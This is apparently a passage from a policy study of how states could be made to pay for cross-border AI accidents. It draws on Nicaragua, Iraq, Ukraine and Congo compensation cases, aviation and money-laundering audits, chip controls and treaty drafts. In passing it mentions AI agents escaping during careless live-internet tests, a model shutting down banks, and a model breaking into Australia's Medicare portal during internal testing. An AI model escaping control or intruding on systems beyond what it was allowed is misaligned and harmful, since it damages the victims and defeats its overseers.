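AI records could be better evidence than outbreak records in some respects. Doctors have to recognize a new disease before they can record it, and the first patients may never have seen a doctor. A developer's computers can log an agent's actions automatically, before anyone knows something has gone wrong. Investigators could also test a saved copy of the model under similar conditions, though it might not behave the same way twice. Some evidence would also be outside the home state's control, in the victims' logs or with foreign cloud providers.

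Companies may also report accidents themselves, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. They want to keep their foreign customers, and their interests can differ from their government's. But a government could order them to stay silent. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri accepted evidence that Chinese officials ordered genomics companies to stop testing samples from Wuhan and to stop releasing the results.

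Logs are also easier to delete or alter than the memories of hundreds of patients. An AI treaty could require developers to send a digital fingerprint of their logs to an international body every day. The fingerprint would show whether anyone had later changed the logs, without revealing their contents. The home state could still withhold the logs, so the treaty would also need a presumption against states that did.

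On the five points, the COVID-19 claims compare with the earlier cases as follows:

| | COVID-19 |
|---|---|
| Who claimed | No country in an international court; Missouri, Mississippi and private plaintiffs in American courts |
| Standard | In the two judgments, American antitrust and consumer law on hoarding; neither decided liability for late notification or a leak |
| Proof | The two states' evidence, which China did not challenge before judgment; China holds the key records on the origin |
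| Payment | None known by November 2026, on judgments of more than $24 billion and $25 billion |
| Change in conduct | Amended health regulations and a pandemic agreement, neither due to a claim; China still withholds data on the origin |

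## Collecting damages from the United States, Iraq and Russia

Missouri sued China in an American court, but some claimants have had the backing of an international court or the United Nations Security Council. Nicaragua won a ruling against the United States in 1986 and received nothing. Iraq paid $52.4 billion for invading Kuwait, and Uganda has been paying Congo in yearly instalments. Russia has paid Ukraine nothing, although Western governments have frozen roughly half of Russia's reserves.

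### Nicaragua's ruling against the United States

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration armed the contra rebels against Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and in early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984, expecting Nicaragua to bring a case at the International Court of Justice, the United States announced that for the next two years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American countries. Nicaragua filed its case on 9 April. The court held that the announcement came too late to block the case, because the United States had promised in 1946 to give six months' notice of any withdrawal.

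After the court ruled in November 1984 that it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

The court gave its judgment in June 1986, relying partly on American officials' own statements and on testimony for Nicaragua by a former CIA analyst. It held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, but not for the abuses they committed. It found that the United States had intervened unlawfully in Nicaragua's affairs by arming and training the contras, and had used unlawful force by mining the harbours and attacking ports and oil installations. It rejected the American argument that these actions were collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador. It also found that the mining and the American trade embargo of 1985 breached a friendship treaty between the two countries.

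The United States therefore owed reparation, but the court left the amount for a later stage. It refused Nicaragua's request for an immediate award of $370.2 million.

Under the UN Charter, a state that wins a case can go to the Security Council if the loser does not comply. Any of the Council's five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto a resolution by voting against it. In October 1986 eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance with the judgment. The United States vetoed it, as it had vetoed a similar one in July. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it has no power to enforce a judgment.

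In 1988 Nicaragua submitted its valuation of the damage, often put at $17 billion. Two years later Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States supported, defeated the Sandinistas in an election. The American government lifted the embargo, promised about $300 million in aid and pressed Chamorro's government to give up the claim. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991. Even if all the promised aid were counted as compensation, it would be less than 2% of $17 billion.

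The prospect of paying did little to restrain the United States. It stopped mining the harbours in the spring of 1984, around the time Nicaragua sued, but protests from allies and a Senate vote of 84 to 12 condemning the mining could also explain the halt. Two days before the 1986 judgment, the House of Representatives approved $100 million for the contras, and Congress gave final approval that autumn. The United States responded most clearly to the lawsuit by trying to remove the court's jurisdiction. A government that feared a claim over an AI accident could do the same, so a liability treaty would need to keep a departing member bound for accidents that happened before it left.

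China refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over its claims in the South China Sea, and it called the tribunal's July 2016 award null and void. That October, after a new Philippine president had chosen not to press the award, China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal. Its coastguard later resumed blocking Philippine boats and firing water cannon at them.

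### How the Security Council made Iraq pay

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February. In April 1991 the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687, which Iraq accepted because the alternative was more war. The resolution made Iraq liable for any direct loss or damage from the invasion, including environmental damage. The Council created the UN Compensation Commission to decide claims and a fund to pay them out of Iraqi oil sales.

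The Commission worked more like an insurance office than a court. The Council had already decided that Iraq was liable, so claimants only had to prove their loss and that the invasion had directly caused it. People who had fled Iraq or Kuwait could claim a fixed sum, usually $2,500 or $4,000, by providing simple evidence that they had left. Expert panels examined large claims more closely. Iraq could comment on reports and on the largest claims, but it had far fewer rights than a defendant in court.

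People, companies, governments and international organisations filed about 2.7 million claims, worth $352.5 billion, with the United Nations Compensation Commission over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, according to Iraq Business News' *UN Reparations Panel Concludes; Iraq pays $52.4bn for Kuwait Invasion* (2022). The Commission accepted about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15% of the amount claimed. It paid the last instalment, $629 million, to Kuwait in January 2022, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022). By then, every successful claimant had received the full award.

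Paying the reparations took 31 years. The Council at first set Iraq's contribution at 30% of its oil revenue and later reduced it, eventually to 3%, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news network. The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations* reports that payments stopped from October 2014 to April 2018, while Iraq fought the Islamic State. The largest award was $14.7 billion to Kuwait's state oil company for the wells that Iraqi troops had set on fire. The Commission approved it in 2000 and paid no interest, although inflation had cut the dollar's value by almost 40% by the last payment in 2022.

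Three conditions made the payments possible:

- **Military defeat.** Iraq had lost the war and could not refuse the ceasefire terms.
- **Council unity.** No permanent member voted against Resolution 687. The Soviet Union was cooperating with the United States, and China did not stand in the way.
- **Revenue that outsiders could control.** Iraq lived on oil exports, and UN sanctions forbade other countries to buy them without the Council's permission.

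Control of oil revenue mattered even after Iraq's defeat. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, rejected the Council's terms for selling oil until 1996, and the fund received very little in those years. Once he agreed, buyers paid into a UN account in New York, and the fund took its share before Iraq received any of the money.

None of the three conditions would hold against the United States or China after an AI accident. Nobody would have defeated them in a war, they could veto any Security Council resolution, and neither depends on a single export. The closest equivalent to Iraqi oil would be the foreign revenue of the home state's AI companies. Suppose the companies sold $100 billion of services a year to the harmed countries, and those countries took 30% of the revenue. Collecting $800 billion would take almost 27 years, even if the companies kept selling and the home state did not retaliate.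 The companies would also raise their prices, so the victims' economies would pay part of the damages.

### The objection that ordinary Iraqis paid

Most of the Iraqis who paid for the invasion of Kuwait had no say in it. Between 1996 and 2003 Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under the UN scheme, and roughly $18 billion of that went to the compensation fund while many Iraqis depended on food rations. The Security Council acknowledged the problem in 2000, when it cut the fund's share from 30% to 25% and directed the difference to the most vulnerable Iraqis.

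Iraq paid about two thirds of the money after the American-led invasion of 2003 removed Saddam. The new government was paying for the acts of a dictator who had persecuted many of its members. It also paid civil servants from its oil revenue, as Rudaw notes, so compensation left less money for their salaries.

But if Iraq had not paid, the victims would have borne the loss. Many of them were also poor, including migrant workers from Egypt, India and Sri Lanka who had fled without their wages or savings. The Commission gave priority to small individual claims. The objection is therefore strongest against the billions paid to Kuwait's government and oil company, which could more easily have waited.

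The same objection applies to state liability for AI, because taxpayers would pay for harm caused by a laboratory in their country that most of them had never heard of. American voters have more influence over their government than Iraqis had over Saddam, but Chinese citizens have little influence over theirs.

The threat of having to pay compensation did not restrain Saddam. On 29 October 1990, while his army occupied Kuwait, the Security Council passed a resolution reminding Iraq that it was liable for any loss caused by the invasion. Four months later the retreating army set fire to more than 600 oil wells, causing the damage that led to the largest award. Saddam may have expected to be overthrown or killed if he lost, in which case a later bill would hardly have mattered to him.

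### The claims bodies for Ukraine

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's supporters have copied part of the Iraqi system without going through the Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The General Assembly recommended a register of damage in November 2022, and the Council of Europe set one up in The Hague in May 2023. The register records claims and evidence but does not decide what anyone should receive.

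On 27 November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, said that people, businesses and public bodies had filed more than 200,000 claims (Interfax-Ukraine, *Special tribunal on crime of aggression against Ukraine to begin work*, 2026). The register had received about 86,000 a year earlier. By the time Sybiha spoke, it had opened all 43 of its categories, from destroyed homes to the state's own losses.

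A separate commission is meant to decide the claims. The Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2025) opened for signature on 16 December 2025. Panels of three experts would assess the claims and recommend amounts to a council of member states. They would take Russia's responsibility as given, as the Iraq commission did with Iraq's. The convention covers acts since 24 February 2022, so it leaves out the seizure of Crimea in 2014.

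By 6 October 2026 the convention had 41 signatories, and ten states and the European Union had ratified it, according to the Council of Europe's *International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. The convention needs 25 ratifications and enough money for the commission's initial work. Sybiha said in late November that it still needed 13 more ratifications, so the commission did not yet exist at the start of December.

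Even a working commission would have no money to pay awards. Under the convention, Russia is expected to fund them, and no other member has to. Claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly permits it. David van Weel, the Dutch foreign minister, said that the commission "offers no guarantee for the damages", according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet.

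Russia could join the commission but is very unlikely to accept the terms. Magliveras (2025), a professor of international law, explains that Russia would have to acknowledge its responsibility, agree to pay the awards and cover the commission's costs from the beginning.

The commission could still be useful if Russia never joined. Its decisions would give negotiators a tested figure for the damage, and claimants would have their evidence on file if money became available. States could set up a similar register after an AI catastrophe without the home state's consent. They would need a way to establish which model caused the harm, whereas attributing missile damage to Russia has not been difficult.

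### Russia's frozen reserves

Ukraine has a better chance of collecting than Nicaragua had because Russia kept much of its savings abroad. Within days of the invasion, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion that belonged to Russia's central bank. About €210 billion of this is in the EU, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear held €185 billion of it according to Euronews (2025), and €204 billion in September 2026 according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026).

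Russia still owns the frozen reserves but cannot move or spend them. Confiscation would transfer them to someone else, such as Ukraine or a compensation fund. The EU had not confiscated any of the reserves by December 2026.

The EU has taken some of the income. When one of Russia's bonds matures, the cash piles up at Euroclear, which invests it and earns a return. Firestone (2026) says in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* that this cash, unlike the reserves themselves, does not belong to Russia. The reserves have produced about €8 billion in extraordinary revenue, of which €3.8 billion has reached Ukraine, according to Fakti.bg's *The EU Will Keep Russian Assets Frozen Until Moscow Pays Reparations*.

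Until December 2025, all EU members had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have ended it. The EU then used an emergency economic power, which requires only a qualified majority, to prohibit returning the money for as long as the threat to its economy lasts. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) calls this a risky legal workaround. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that it is unlawful because the EU used an economic power to conduct foreign policy. If a court agreed, the freeze would again depend on every member's vote.

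That same month, EU leaders discussed a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen reserves, but Belgium resisted because it feared Russian lawsuits. The leaders decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead. Ukraine has to repay the loan only if Russia pays reparations, and the EU reserves the right to use the frozen money if Russia does not.

In August 2026, as Ukraine's needs grew, four member states renewed the push to use the reserves, as Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) reports. On 18 November the European Commission proposed to lend another €45 billion in 2027, again with borrowed money and on similar terms. EU governments and the European Parliament still had to approve the proposal.

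A group led by the commentator Hugo Dixon proposes moving the reserves from Euroclear to a new EU custodian. Berliner Zeitung's *Euroclear warnt vor Zugriff auf russische Milliarden* explains that Russia's central bank would still own them, so the move would not in itself be confiscation. Dixon argues that the EU could withstand Russian pressure better than one company or country. Euroclear's Edwin De Pauw replied at a parliamentary hearing in November that courts in other countries might still hold the company liable. He wanted guarantees that member states would pay promptly for any losses and warned that investors might take their money out of Europe.

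In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank 18.2 trillion roubles, about $250 billion, over the freeze of the bank's assets. Euroclear lost two appeals, according to Freedom Bunker's *Moscow Threatens ‘Painful Response’ If Europe Seizes Russian Assets* (2026). The company does not recognise the court's jurisdiction, but the central bank could try to seize its property in countries such as China, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Euroclear says that sanctions and Russian countermeasures cost it €233 million in the first nine months of the year.

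Confiscating Russia's reserves would not pay for all the damage. The estimated cost of rebuilding Ukraine is almost three times the value of the Russian reserves held at Euroclear, according to the Kyiv Independent. A peace settlement might also return some of the money to Russia in exchange for ending the war. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, expects governments to discuss the final use of the reserves during peace talks.

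Russia does not appear to have considered the possibility of a freeze before it invaded. It had moved some of its reserves out of dollars since 2014 but left about half where Western governments could freeze them. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said in March 2022 that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze. A penalty cannot deter a state that does not expect it, and the freeze has not persuaded Russia to stop fighting since. Other governments have now seen that reserves held abroad can be frozen, and a home state that expected large AI claims could bring its money back first.

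### What countermeasures allow

A state that freezes another state's reserves would normally break its obligation to respect that state's property. It can try to justify the freeze as a countermeasure, which the 2001 articles on state responsibility permit only under strict conditions. The injured state may act only against the state that broke the rules, and only to make it comply. It must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must end the countermeasure once the other state complies.

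The ban on force covers threats, so Kenya could not threaten to bomb a data centre to enforce a claim over a rogue AI model. Countermeasures must also respect fundamental human rights and the protection of diplomats and embassies.

The response must be proportionate to the injury and take into account the seriousness of the breach. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1997 in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned a joint project set up by treaty, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water for its own use. The court found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. After an AI accident that did $1 billion of damage, a claimant would struggle to justify freezing $100 billion in assets.

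Countermeasures are meant to bring the other state back into compliance, so they should be reversible as far as possible. A freeze easily meets this condition, since the holder can release the money the next day. Most lawyers think confiscation does not. Supporters of confiscation reply that money is interchangeable, so a government could always repay an equal sum, and that taking the money would only settle a debt Russia already owes. But no tribunal with jurisdiction over Russia has yet fixed the amount of that debt.

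States also disagree about who may take countermeasures. Ukraine is clearly an injured state, but Russia has not invaded Belgium, which holds the reserves. The International Law Commission could not settle whether other states may take countermeasures when the breach concerns the international community as a whole, as aggression does. Its articles allow those states to take "lawful measures" but do not define the term. Supporters of a broad right cite the many sanctions that uninjured states have imposed on Russia and, earlier, on other countries. Critics fear that powerful countries would appoint themselves enforcers. Estonia has said that other states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyberattack, and France has said that they may not.

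A claim over AI would face this dispute if only one country were harmed. A government's failure to supervise a laboratory probably does not breach a duty owed to all states, so Germany could not safely freeze American property because a model had shut down Kenya's banks. If the same model had also damaged German hospitals, Germany would be an injured state and could take countermeasures itself. A catastrophe on several continents would therefore give many states a right to countermeasures, including some rich enough to inflict serious economic harm.

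Strict liability would complicate countermeasures, which are available only against a state that has broken a rule. If a treaty made the home state liable without fault, the accident itself might not break any rule, and the breach would come only when the state refused to pay what it owed. Claimants would therefore need a tribunal to fix the amount before they could safely take countermeasures, whereas under a due diligence rule they could do so as soon as they had good evidence of the government's negligence.

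How useful a freeze is also depends on what the home state keeps abroad. China holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, much of it in dollars and euros. The American government needs few reserves because it borrows in its own currency, and holds only about $40 billion in foreign currency. American companies own far more abroad, but their property does not belong to the government. Missouri met the same obstacle with Chinese farmland. Western countries could therefore put more pressure on China by freezing its assets than anyone could put on the United States, though China could respond by seizing foreign-owned factories on its territory.

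Small countries have trouble using even a clear legal right to retaliate. The World Trade Organization found that American restrictions on online gambling broke a promise to Antigua and Barbuda. In 2013 it let the islands stop protecting American copyrights and patents, up to a value of $21 million a year. Antigua is not known to have used this permission, and the dispute has continued. A large group of countries that agreed before any accident to exclude the responsible state from trade might do better than a single claimant deciding afterwards.

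### Why Uganda pays Congo

Uganda sent troops into the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1998 and occupied part of the north-east. Congo sued the following year. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for unlawful force, killings by its soldiers and the looting of gold, diamonds and timber. The two governments failed to agree on compensation over the next decade, and Congo returned to the court.

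Congo asked for more than $11 billion. In February 2022 the court awarded $325 million, or about 3% of that:

- $225 million for harm to people
- $40 million for damage to property
- $60 million for natural resources

Records from the war were too poor to prove most individual losses, so the court relied heavily on UN reports and experts it had appointed, and set overall sums within the range the evidence suggested. A tribunal hearing claims over AI harm could estimate damage the same way if thousands of hospitals and businesses had lost their records in the attack.

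The court ordered Uganda to pay $65 million each September from 2022 to 2026, with 6% interest on late payments. Uganda's government called the award unfair but paid the first instalment on time, and it had paid $195 million by 2024.

The award was small enough for Uganda to pay. Each instalment was about half a percent of its annual budget, and the court had concluded that Uganda could afford the total. Uganda had also accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1963 and taken part in the case throughout, so it could not easily reject the result.

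Uganda also had political reasons to pay. By 2022 its troops were back in eastern Congo, this time with the Congolese government's permission, to fight a rebel group that threatened both countries. Uganda was also building roads there to increase trade. Refusing to pay would have put these more valuable projects at risk. The United States might pay a modest award for AI harm to an ally for similar reasons, particularly if American companies wanted to build data centres there.

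The case is weaker evidence of deterrence. In July 2000 the court ordered both countries to refrain from armed action, but the Ugandan occupation lasted almost three more years. Uganda withdrew its troops in 2003 after a peace agreement and pressure from other governments, two years before the court ruled on its responsibility. The award has not clearly changed Uganda's conduct either. In 2024 UN experts reported that Ugandan officers were supporting the M23, another rebel group in Congo, but Uganda denied it.

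The four cases compare as follows on the points used for the earlier ones:

| | Nicaragua | Kuwait | Ukraine | Congo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who claimed | Nicaragua, against the United States | People, companies, governments and international organisations, against Iraq | People, businesses and public bodies, against Russia | Congo, against Uganda |
| Standard | Unlawful force and intervention, and breach of a treaty | Liability for direct loss, set by the Security Council | Responsibility for wrongful acts, which the claims commission will take as given | Unlawful force, abuses by soldiers and looting |
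| Proof | American officials' statements and witness testimony | Simple documents for small claims, expert review for large ones | Evidence filed with the register; no decisions yet | UN reports and court-appointed experts |
| Payment | Nothing | $52.4 billion by January 2022 | No reparations from Russia by December 2026 | $195 million by 2024, of $325 million awarded |
| Change in conduct | Withdrawal from the court's general jurisdiction; aid to the contras continued | None before the payments; Iraq burned the oil wells after a warning about liability | None; Russia kept fighting | Withdrawal in 2003, mainly because of a peace agreement and outside pressure |

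## The proposal to certify countries and exclude others from AI trade

Claimants have rarely collected from a powerful state after the harm. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that would put pressure on governments earlier, by excluding countries that supervise AI badly from AI trade. The proposal is modelled on the international rules for airlines, shipping and banks.

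### How certification would work

Governments would first agree on minimum standards for regulating AI and set up an International AI Organization. The organization would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether a government had put the standards into law and could enforce them. Each government would keep supervising its own developers, partly because foreign inspectors in a leading laboratory might take its methods back to their own countries. A country too small to run an inspectorate could ask the organization to inspect its companies.

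The standards could require licences for developers that train large models, for each model trained with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

Members would enforce the standards through their own trade laws, by refusing imports whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. Trager and colleagues suggest eventually making these restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would not depend on a few governments volunteering to punish the rest. However, if a country with a large market left the scheme, others might follow.

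A country can be excluded for failing an inspection, so nobody first has to suffer harm, prove its cause, find a court or collect a payment. A country that let its developers test agents carelessly on the live internet could lose its certificate before any agent escaped. Unlike a safety rule for imported products, the standards could also cover internal tests of unreleased models, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

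In the earlier invented example, restraint costs a government $4 billion a year more than it saves at home. Suppose its developers earn $20 billion a year in profit abroad, half of it in the coalition's markets. If the government counts its companies' losses as its own, it will choose restraint once it thinks the coalition is at least 40% likely to exclude them otherwise, even if it expects to pay no compensation.

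The import rule would be hard to apply to ordinary goods. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. A coalition could more easily start with AI services, since it knows which company sells them. But it would have little power over a developer that gives its models away. The proposal also leaves out military and intelligence systems, so a government laboratory could cause a catastrophe without breaking the rules.

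Trager and colleagues think trade law would permit the restrictions, because it has exceptions for protecting life and national security. A World Trade Organization panel might ask how much a ban reduced the danger and whether a milder measure would be enough. Agreed international standards would help the coalition answer these questions.

### What aviation audits have achieved

The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national regulators. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. It usually lets existing flights continue and blocks new ones.

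This has led some large countries to make changes. India lost its top American rating in January 2014 and regained it in April 2015 after hiring more inspectors. Mexico lost its rating in May 2021, changed its aviation law, and regained it in September 2023. In the meantime, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, while American airlines could still add routes to Mexico.

The worldwide safety record is weaker evidence. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines and navigation must explain much of the improvement, and the figures do not isolate the effect of audits.

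Audits have done less to change Russia's conduct. In 2022 Russia put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register, violating international rules. The UN agency issued a safety warning and the American regulator downgraded Russia, but Russian airlines kept flying the planes at home.

Other countries have excluded an American product before. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane on 11 March, the European Union followed the next day, and the United States gave in on 13 March. But the two crashes had killed 346 people, and airlines had other planes to fly. The grounding also covered only one model, and nobody proposed extending it to every American aircraft because the American regulator had failed.

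### What the money-laundering lists have achieved

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that fall short, a grey list and a blacklist. According to FATF's *grey list* (2026), grey-listed countries have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline while FATF monitors them more closely. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports that the blacklist still consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar at the end of October. FATF asks for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

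FATF cannot punish anyone itself. It relies on private banks to avoid the countries it lists, according to Lawfare, an American legal publication. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that banks did avoid listed countries, and that listing led significantly more states to make terrorist financing a crime. Using quarterly banking data for 2010 to 2015, Morse linked a listing to a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank liabilities.

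Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, reran that analysis. In their 2024 version, they point out that missing data had left only ten of the 47 listed countries in the original model. When they included all 47, the fall shrank to between 2% and 3%, too small to distinguish from chance. They think banks rely more on detailed reports about individual clients than on country lists. Governments still change their laws because they believe a listing will hurt.

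Newer work does find financial harm from grey-listing. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) compared flows of money just before and after grey-listing and tracked them over several quarters, controlling for other economic changes. Inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, and countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss after leaving the list. The damage was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. The study does not measure whether money laundering declined.

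Money laundering may not have declined as much as the new laws suggest. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states comply or largely comply with the requirement to make money laundering a crime. Yet when researchers posed as suspicious customers, banks often failed to screen them, and wealthy countries were among the worst. An AI organisation would need similar tests, such as asking data centres to host an unlicensed training run and counting how many agree.

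FATF has treated powerful countries more gently, though not always. It put Russia on an early blacklist in 2000. Russia passed a money-laundering law the next year, left the list in 2002 and joined FATF in 2003. After the invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not list it. *Global financial watchdog FATF once again refuses to include Russia* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024) reports that an attempt to blacklist Russia in October 2024 failed because China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Brazil objected. Vesti.ru, a Russian state outlet, reported in October 2026 that Russia was on neither the blacklist nor the grey list.

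The United States has never been on either list. In 2016 FATF gave it the lowest rating for transparency about company ownership, but that alone was not enough for a listing. Congress then required companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American ones. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the country in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. In 2019 the European Commission drew up its own list, which included Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and EU members unanimously rejected the list.

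### Chip controls on China

The United States has already tried to deny a rival the inputs for AI. In October 2022 it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands and Japan later restricted exports of chipmaking machines. These countries could restrict the supply because few companies make the essential chips and equipment. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory.

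The controls have hurt Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip ban, not money. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main alternative supplier, could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions worldwide. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their survey of AI supercomputers and China had 15%. Higher spending by American companies also contributed to that gap.

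The delay has nevertheless been short. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. It trained the underlying model on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, before the United States tightened them. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad and buy smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The size of the delay is uncertain because nobody knows how far Chinese developers would have got with unlimited chips.

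The United States has also wavered in its commitment. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and carmakers need. Within weeks China agreed to suspend those controls, and the United States agreed in return to suspend a recent extension of its export restrictions. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue.

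The controls provide little evidence about how well certification would work, because they give China no way to regain access to the chips. Even if the Chinese government inspected its laboratories perfectly, it would face the same restrictions. India and Mexico, by contrast, changed their aviation oversight because they knew that doing so would restore their access.

### Who could exclude the United States

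Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory cut off American developers as well, but doing so would probably hurt the coalition first. Taiwan relies on American weapons and South Korea on American troops. ASML's machines depend on a light source made in California, and TSMC now produces advanced chips in Arizona.

A broad ban on American services would also disrupt European hospitals and banks, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of Europe's cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. Europe has its own developers, such as France's Mistral, and anyone can download Chinese models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for slightly more downloads of new open models than American developers did. But a coalition could not recommend Chinese models unless it was willing to certify China.

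The United States has also shown that it will retaliate over measures much milder than exclusion from AI trade. Canada dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries that taxed or regulated American technology companies.

A narrower exclusion can still work against a company. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service within a month after adding privacy notices and age checks. Those changes cost OpenAI little. An exclusion would have to cover a larger market to make a developer give up a dangerous training run, and a still larger one to make Congress pass a law.

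For now, a coalition without the United States could probably exclude a smaller home state, but not the United States as a whole. The coalition could still refuse American AI for particular uses, such as running power grids. China is easier to deprive of chips, but doing so would require American help.

### Treaties that would ban dangerous development

Some writers want to ban the most dangerous work. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would prohibit all AI systems, civilian or military, above 10²⁴ computing operations. At that size, Trager and colleagues would only start to require a licence. The model OpenAI used for ChatGPT in 2023 probably took about twenty times as many operations.

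The most detailed draft is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Members would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth) into monitored sites. They would normally not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty. A new agency could order inspections by majority vote of its 15-member council. The United States and China would have seats on the council but no veto.

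If sanctions and other measures failed, Yudkowsky and Soares's draft would let members sabotage or bomb data centres, including those of countries that had never joined. The draft presents this as self-defence, but self-defence requires an actual or imminent armed attack, and most lawyers would not count a dangerous training run as one. Bombing a data centre in the United States or China would also risk nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead has the United States and China lead the coalition and check each other's compliance. If both countries wanted the ban, this would make it much easier to enforce.

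Neither Miotti's draft nor Yudkowsky and Soares's requires a state to compensate the victims of an accident, though models below the limit could still shut down a hospital. Liability could fill that gap. It would also give each member a financial reason to look for illegal training on its territory, and let other members respond to a minor breach by demanding compensation rather than imposing sanctions or using force.

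Liability cannot replace a ban on work that might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to claim compensation. It also works badly against a government that expects to gain more power from a dangerous system than it would lose by paying damages. In both cases, other states need to stop the work beforehand, and a promise to pay damages might even look like permission to continue.

### Certification with security posted in advance

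A coalition could combine certification with liability. To earn a certificate, a home state would accept strict liability for catastrophic harm abroad, agree to a tribunal, and deposit money or other assets as security with a custodian outside the country before any accident. If the tribunal made an award, the custodian would pay the victims without needing the home state's consent, and the state would have to replenish the security or lose its certificate. The security would stay in place for several years after a state left, to cover accidents discovered late.

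States have used both parts of this design before. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, $1 billion of Iran's frozen money went into an account to pay American claimants, and Iran promised to keep at least $500 million there. A tribunal in The Hague decided the claims, and Americans received more than $2 billion. Iran let the balance fall below the minimum in the 1990s, but most private claimants had been paid by then. Many countries also tie market access to insurance by turning away large oil tankers that lack a certificate of insurance against spills.

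An AI account would have to hold assets that would keep their value even if the home state refused to cooperate. American government bonds would be poor security for a claim against the American government, which could stop paying on them. Gold or other countries' bonds would be safer.

Suppose the home state in the example posts $200 billion, a quarter of the foreign harm from its $1 trillion catastrophe, and claimants have a 70% chance of proving their case. Restraint would then save the government $1.4 billion a year in expected payments and narrow the $4 billion gap to $2.6 billion. The government would prefer restraint to cheating if it saw more than a 26% risk of losing $10 billion in profits, compared with 40% under certification alone.

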